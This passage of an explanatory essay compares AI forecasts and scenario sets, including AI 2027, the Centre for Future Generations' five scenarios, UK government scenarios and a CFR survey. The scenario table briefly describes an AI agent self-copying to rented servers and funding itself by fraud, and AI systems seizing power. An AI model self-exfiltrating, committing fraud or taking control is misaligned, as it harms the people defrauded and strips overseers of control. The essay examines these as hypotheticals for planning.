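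The forecasters replied that they had meant the curve as a simplified illustration and had run out of time to replace it with a real run of their forecasting model. They later found that the program also mistakenly made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon itself, so the curve rose too quickly in 2025 before reaching about the right level in early 2027. They apologised and corrected the website, but pointed out that the error had worked against them, because new AI models would have looked better next to the lower curve from their actual forecasting model.

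The grading supports this defence. By February 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI progress could therefore be judged a third slower than predicted or on schedule, depending on which of the two is taken as the prediction. A public forecast should come with the exact numbers behind it, so that everyone can grade the same prediction.

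### Forecasts that change the outcome

Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and congressional staff and employees of the leading AI companies have taken part in the tabletop exercise. An audience like that could affect what happens, as Alexander hoped it would. In the story, researchers let AI think in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read. A wiki page on *AI 2027* quotes Alexander's hope that researchers facing this choice will remember it as "the decision that doomed humanity" in the story.

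If they do remember and decide against it, the forecast will have helped to make itself wrong. Such a forecast is hard to calibrate. Suppose that a reckless AI race has a 70% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every percentage point in a published forecast alarms people enough to lower the chance by half a point. Publishing 70% would then lower the true chance to 35%. The only figure that remains correct after publication is about 47%, because 70 − 47/2 ≈ 47. Publishing 70% would be less accurate but would do more to prevent the race.

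A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Officials who read that China will steal the leading model and race ahead may decide that their own country must not slow down. Investors who expect superintelligence in 2027 may fund the computing power it requires. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but they cannot control what readers conclude from it.

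The total effect of *AI 2027* is unknowable because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But some of its predictions are much less open to influence than others. SWE-bench scores in the summer of 2025 were lower than it predicted, and a warning about superintelligence in 2027 is very unlikely to have held them down, so that miss was an ordinary forecasting error. The scenario could more easily influence the votes, treaties and safety decisions that come later in the story, because the people who make such decisions are among its readers. If those predictions fail, the team may be tempted to say that its warning worked. It could make that claim credible by naming in advance the decisions it expects to influence, and then asking the people who made them what changed their minds.

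## Sets of alternative scenarios: planning without a single forecast

*AI 2027* follows one course of events to two endings. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives the whole story a very low probability. Scenario planners instead look for decisions that would have acceptable results in several contrasting futures.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

The method began in military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. Nobody had fought such a war, so planners had no record from which to calculate odds. Kahn wanted officials to work through situations they preferred not to think about.

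The oil company Shell adapted the method for business around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, separated what was settled, such as demand from existing cars and factories, from what was open, such as whether oil-producing countries would restrict supply. In 1972 they presented managers with scenarios that included a sharp rise in the oil price. An embargo by Arab producers in October 1973 helped cause such a rise, and Shell is said to have adjusted faster than its rivals.

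Wack's distinction is useful for AI too. If investment fell, for example, larger models would still appear for a while, because companies would finish the data centres they were already building.

### Grids and combinations

Many planners use a two-axis grid. They list the forces that could shape the future and pick two "critical uncertainties", which are forces that are both very important and very uncertain. Using these as the axes gives four quadrants, and the planners write a story for each. Four stories are easy to remember, but planners have to ignore every other uncertainty or attach it to one of the two axes.

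Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to list all the possible kinds of jet engine. Planners write down the possible states of each factor, form every combination, and discard those that contain an inconsistent pair. When there are many factors, checking pairs is much less work than checking every combination. For example, nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of states.

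Suppose a planner chooses three factors for AI in 2030. Progress has stalled, continued or accelerated, few or many developers can build the best systems, and there either is or isn't a binding treaty. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The planner rules out a treaty if progress has stalled, because governments would have little reason to limit a technology that had stopped advancing. The planner also rules out many leading developers if progress has accelerated, because whoever had the most chips would pull ahead. Eight combinations remain:

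| Progress | Few developers, no treaty | Few developers, treaty | Many developers, no treaty | Many developers, treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Keep | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| Continued | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Accelerated | Keep | Keep | Discard | Discard |

The planner would then merge similar combinations into three or four scenarios and test decisions against them. A hospital that signed a ten-year contract with one AI supplier might do well if progress stalled but badly if many developers competed and prices fell. A two-year contract might cost a little more but would be acceptable in every scenario.

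The two futures the planner excluded are both logically possible. They could happen if stolen or published research kept many developers level with each other even while progress accelerated.

### Five scenarios for advanced AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* applies this method on a larger scale. The Centre, a think tank in Brussels, developed the set for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. There are five scenarios, each with two endings:

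| Scenario | Course of events | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and funding run short, and cheap open models spread | AI settles into modest, useful roles, or a research group breaks an open model's safeguards and cyberattacks spread |
| Big AI | Agents become useful but still need supervision, and a few US companies dominate | European and open rivals survive, or US companies suspend services in Europe |
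| Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly by fraud and theft | A treaty licenses developers, or the US and China drift back into competition |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state projects | War over Taiwan, or a nuclear stand-off that leads to inspections |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development, with Chinese open models close behind | Great abundance with little human control, or AI systems seize power in 2032 |

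The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research done by AI makes progress fast, and in whether one actor or several lead development. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations says it started with 25 underlying factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and were as causally independent as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, AI counts as having automated AI research if it could make the whole process at least three times as fast. An international agreement counts if it is binding and at least 20 countries or regions join, including the US, the EU and China.

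The thresholds make the scenarios clearer but discard a lot of information. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, only partly because of AI. This counts as a "no" on the Centre's question, just as it would if AI had not helped at all.

The Centre describes four of its exclusions:

- a US–China race between state projects without AI that has automated research
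- one developer at least a year ahead of all others while the US is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement
- powerful open models without large-scale misuse
- no reliable way to align very capable AI, in a world where AI has not automated research.

Together, these rules would remove 302 of the 512 combinations, leaving 210. The further reduction to about ten stories therefore came from the Centre's judgement about which combinations were plausible, relevant and different enough to keep.

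Some of the exclusions are questionable. The first assumes that governments would not race without real gains from automated research, but a race can start from a mistaken belief. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent gap with the Soviet Union. The second exclusion seems sound if the leading developer is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China would also be under a year, so the rule excludes a clear Chinese lead in any world without an agreement. The Centre probably did not intend this, since it misstates its own definition of a narrow US lead when explaining the rule. The third exclusion is openly a choice, as the Centre considered harmless open models possible but thought misuse was more relevant to policy.

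Twenty outside experts commented on drafts. The first draft assumed that the arms race must end in open conflict, and one of their suggestions led the Centre to add a second ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the twenty, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s computing forecasts as an upper limit for its own. Similarities between Take-off and *AI 2027* are therefore not independent evidence for either.

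### Where shocks enter

The original list of 25 factors included many disruptors and possible wild cards, such as a global recession, a public backlash, the theft of company secrets and a Chinese move against Taiwan. The Centre for Future Generations classed these as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly because they change the chances of the core factors. A Taiwan crisis, for example, would cut the supply of chips and make an arms race more likely.

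The shocks reappear in the stories as turning points. The plot of Diplomacy depends on the escaped AI agent, and both endings of Arms race begin with a crisis over Taiwan. In Take-off, terrorists release an engineered virus at an airport in 2029. This ties each shock to one future. A Taiwan crisis could also happen in a world where AI progress had slowed, but a minister who tested a plan only against Plateau and Big AI would not test it against such a crisis. Planners can fix this by adding the same few shocks to every scenario.

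### The five scenarios after twenty months

The scenarios end between 2028 and 2032, apart from an epilogue that reaches 2196, but their early parts can already be compared with events. Plateau has been the least accurate. It describes progress flattening by late 2026 for lack of data and investment. In fact, METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in annualised revenue.

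The Big AI scenario was right that a few American companies would lead and that agents would spread through office work. But it also assumed that AI still could not do original research, and AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 contradict this. The scenario put Chinese companies more than a year behind by early 2027. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British report published in June 2026, casts doubt on that lag. It names China as the leader in open models and puts the gap between open and closed models at about three months.

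Of the scenarios, Take-off best matches the pace of progress. In it, a new generation of agents greatly improves software engineering in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By the middle of the year, AI has doubled the rate of algorithmic progress but made overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, because a shortage of chips delays experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated a figure of 1.7 for November, using METR's uncertain data on one company.

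The Centre also gave numbers for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. In Take-off, the best score rises from 0.75 to 1.21 during 2025, a gain of 0.46, while in the slower scenarios it rises by roughly 0.05 to 0.1. In the AI Digest's survey, which started from a different baseline, the score rose from 0.61 to 1.13, a gain of 0.52.

This favours fast progress over slow progress but does little to show which of the three fast scenarios is closest. The Centre used the same text for some scenarios until an event separated them, and the fast ones differ mainly in politics. The political evidence is mixed. In Arms race, China's AI companies have formed a single consortium with the government by late 2026. *AI 2027* includes a similar merger, which its authors said had not happened as of August. Public evidence cannot rule out the secret American project in the same story. OpenAI's pause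 in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, resembles the early warnings in Diplomacy, but the company stopped voluntarily and resumed within two weeks.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is an earlier set, which the office wrote quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It used five critical uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The office then scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

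| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. The office left out largely favourable futures because it wanted problems to test policies on. It also assumed that the British government would do nothing new about AI before 2030, an assumption it called implausible. The scenarios are useful for testing policies, but they do not represent the range of likely outcomes.

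All five scenarios in the 2023 set make access to AI either very open or very restricted, because they start from extremes. Access in 2026 is in between, with a few companies leading and open models of similar ability following within months. Policies need to allow for a short period in which only a few companies have a new capability, and none of the five scenarios describes such a period.

Of the earlier scenarios, AI Disappoints has held up worst. It describes AI improving more slowly than many expected and investors looking elsewhere. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies instead more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Its 2026 set still includes a scenario of slow progress, but from a much higher starting point. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the new scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts on tasks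 where a computer can check the answer.

Even the new lower limit may be too low. The lowest score for capability in 2030 describes AI that supports scientific discovery but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Less than three months after the office published this, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents built on human work, and mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so the description may still fit biology or physics. But a policy team that treats Slow Burn as the minimum for 2030 would be assuming that AI will help mathematicians less than it already does.

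### Experts on a two-axis grid

Governments usually write scenarios and leave out the odds. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, drew up a grid and asked people where on it they expected the world to be in 2035. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire, had two sliders. One ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens. The other ran from common rules with enforcement to a separate framework for each major country. The four quadrants were:

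| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested hegemony | Regulated bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented multipolarity | Inclusive governance |

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the 362 responses CFR collected between April and June 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented governance. On capability, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. Only 10% chose a point near the middle, so an average would have represented few respondents' views. CFR suggests that one group expects the best AI to keep needing enormous amounts of data and computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make the best AI cheap.

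If answers on the two axes were unrelated, about 43% of respondents would fall in fragmented multipolarity (0.54 × 0.8) and 37% in contested hegemony (0.46 × 0.8). These are shares of people, not probabilities, a point on which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report needed a correction in 2025. They also depend on who answered. CFR recruited mostly its own members, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, and 41% of those who gave an age were 65 or older. Only 32% of the oldest group expected concentration, compared with about 57% of the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, so the overall majority for diffusion came from the oldest respondents.

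The survey's questions about disruptors may be its most useful part for planners. CFR asked how each of seven events would shift people's estimates if it happened within three years. More than 65% thought a major open release would spread capability, and more than 60% thought nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate it. Over 70% expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, while 53% expected a US–China conflict to fragment it. Unlike the Centre's stories, these answers let a planner apply the same shock to any starting point.

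### The dispute over probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a fuller case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability: counting past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar people; calculating it from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts; and relying on a forecaster's good record on comparable questions. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, there is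 no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

Evidence from forecasting research supports planning with several scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with their views about this century's risks. In a later survey, changing the question format enormously changed the median estimate of extinction risk. An estimate that varies so much with the format cannot support a cost-benefit calculation.

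The argument is much weaker for questions that resolve soon. Forecasters have several years of data on time horizons, benchmark scores and revenues, and they learn within months how accurate their forecasts were. A planner could reasonably put a probability on AI progress slowing sharply in 2027, which would separate Plateau from the fast scenarios, while declining to put one on Loss of control.

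Critics of scenarios without probabilities reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion now on retraining and benefit systems, which would save £10 billion if AI caused mass unemployment. The spending pays off on average if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10%. Ministers who understand these figures and refuse to spend are acting as though the chance is lower. But they don't need a precise estimate. If all the credible estimates are above 10%, the choice is clear, and if they run from 5% to 40%, it is worth paying for better evidence.

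This arithmetic breaks down when the possible loss is enormous, because any small chance of extinction could justify almost any expense. That is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor distrust it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about preparing for early AGI. They add that excessive caution does real harm that is hard to count, such as when research never gets started.

Another objection is that people will assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. Some will choose the scenario that requires the least change. Others will treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Two of the five scenarios in the British set of 2026 have slower progress and one has a take-off, so these readers would infer a 40% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of a take-off, though nobody at the office estimated either figure. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider raised this problem in 2001 about the United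 Nations climate panel's emissions scenarios, which also had no probabilities. Vividness can also distort the probabilities people assign. When the Government Office for Science showed its 2023 scenarios to members of the public, the participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

Planners can avoid weighting the scenarios only if one option does well enough in all of them, as the hospital's two-year contract does. Even then, they have given zero weight to the futures they left out. For example, none of the Centre's ten endings includes a clear Chinese lead, so a plan that works in all ten has not been tested against one.

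### Combining scenarios with forecasts

Several methods are meant to keep the variety of scenarios while adding some of the discipline of forecasts. Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework draws on scenario network mapping, in which participants chart possible events and connect each one to the events that could lead to it. Unlike a story, the map does not depend on a single sequence of events, because several routes can lead to the same outcome. Gruetzemacher proposed combining such maps with experts' probabilities to give each route a timeline. This is difficult because it requires many estimates. An event with three possible causes, each of which may or may not happen, needs up to eight conditional probabilities. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, have also used a workshop to combine scenarios with forecasts.

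Role-play adds players with different goals. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, developed a game with Gruetzemacher and James Fox in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) reports on more than 30 sessions with between 3 and 70 participants. Players make moves that a single writer might not think of, and they see how rivals respond. But the organisers decide how fast technology advances and what each action can achieve. If eight games in ten ended in a race, that would partly reflect these rules and would not show that a real race was 80% likely.

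Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, especially those that are plausible, serious and neglected. They separate investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff to evaluate AI, from policies that make sense only if advanced AI comes soon. They also match the timing of a response to its purpose. Security measures should begin once a capability is demonstrated, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but work on the systems for delivering it must start earlier because they take years to build.

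Their examples of triggers for reassessing plans include AI that can complete multiweek software projects without help. Whether AI can already do this depends on the test. Naam's conversion for September put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours for 80% success, which is less than a working week. METR's usual ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons implies about 107 to 160 hours for 50% success, or roughly three to four working weeks. Yet OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. A usable trigger would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and who judges the results.

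Another example of a trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. Companies hold most of the evidence for that, so an agency would need access to their data before it could use the trigger.

Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits an agency only to hold a review by a certain date. This would stop officials from putting off the question each time AI reached a milestone.

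### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

The usual evidence for scenario planning is Shell's experience in 1973, a single success described largely by people who worked on the scenarios. Companies whose scenarios missed an important event have less reason to publicise them.

Experiments have had mixed results. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that people widened their ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. Wider ranges would help many AI forecasters, such as the AI 2025 respondents whose ranges for company revenue were too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made students less susceptible to how a problem was framed and improved their decisions. However, students doing an exercise are in a very different position from ministers, who have to deal with budgets and opponents.

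In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that experts who explored many detailed scenarios for a country's future came to see too many of them as likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view, normally the better forecasters, were the most affected. Scenarios may therefore help people whose expectations are too narrow but mislead people who already consider many possibilities. Anyone who assigns probabilities to scenarios should at least check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

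The available evidence on AI scenarios shows that they are used, but not whether they improve policy. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its scenarios to test policies and that demand for them is regular. The office could test whether the scenarios help by giving them to a randomly chosen group of policy teams and asking those teams and the remaining ones to write down their plans and reasons. A few years later, reviewers who did not know which teams had used the scenarios could judge how well each plan had coped with what happened.
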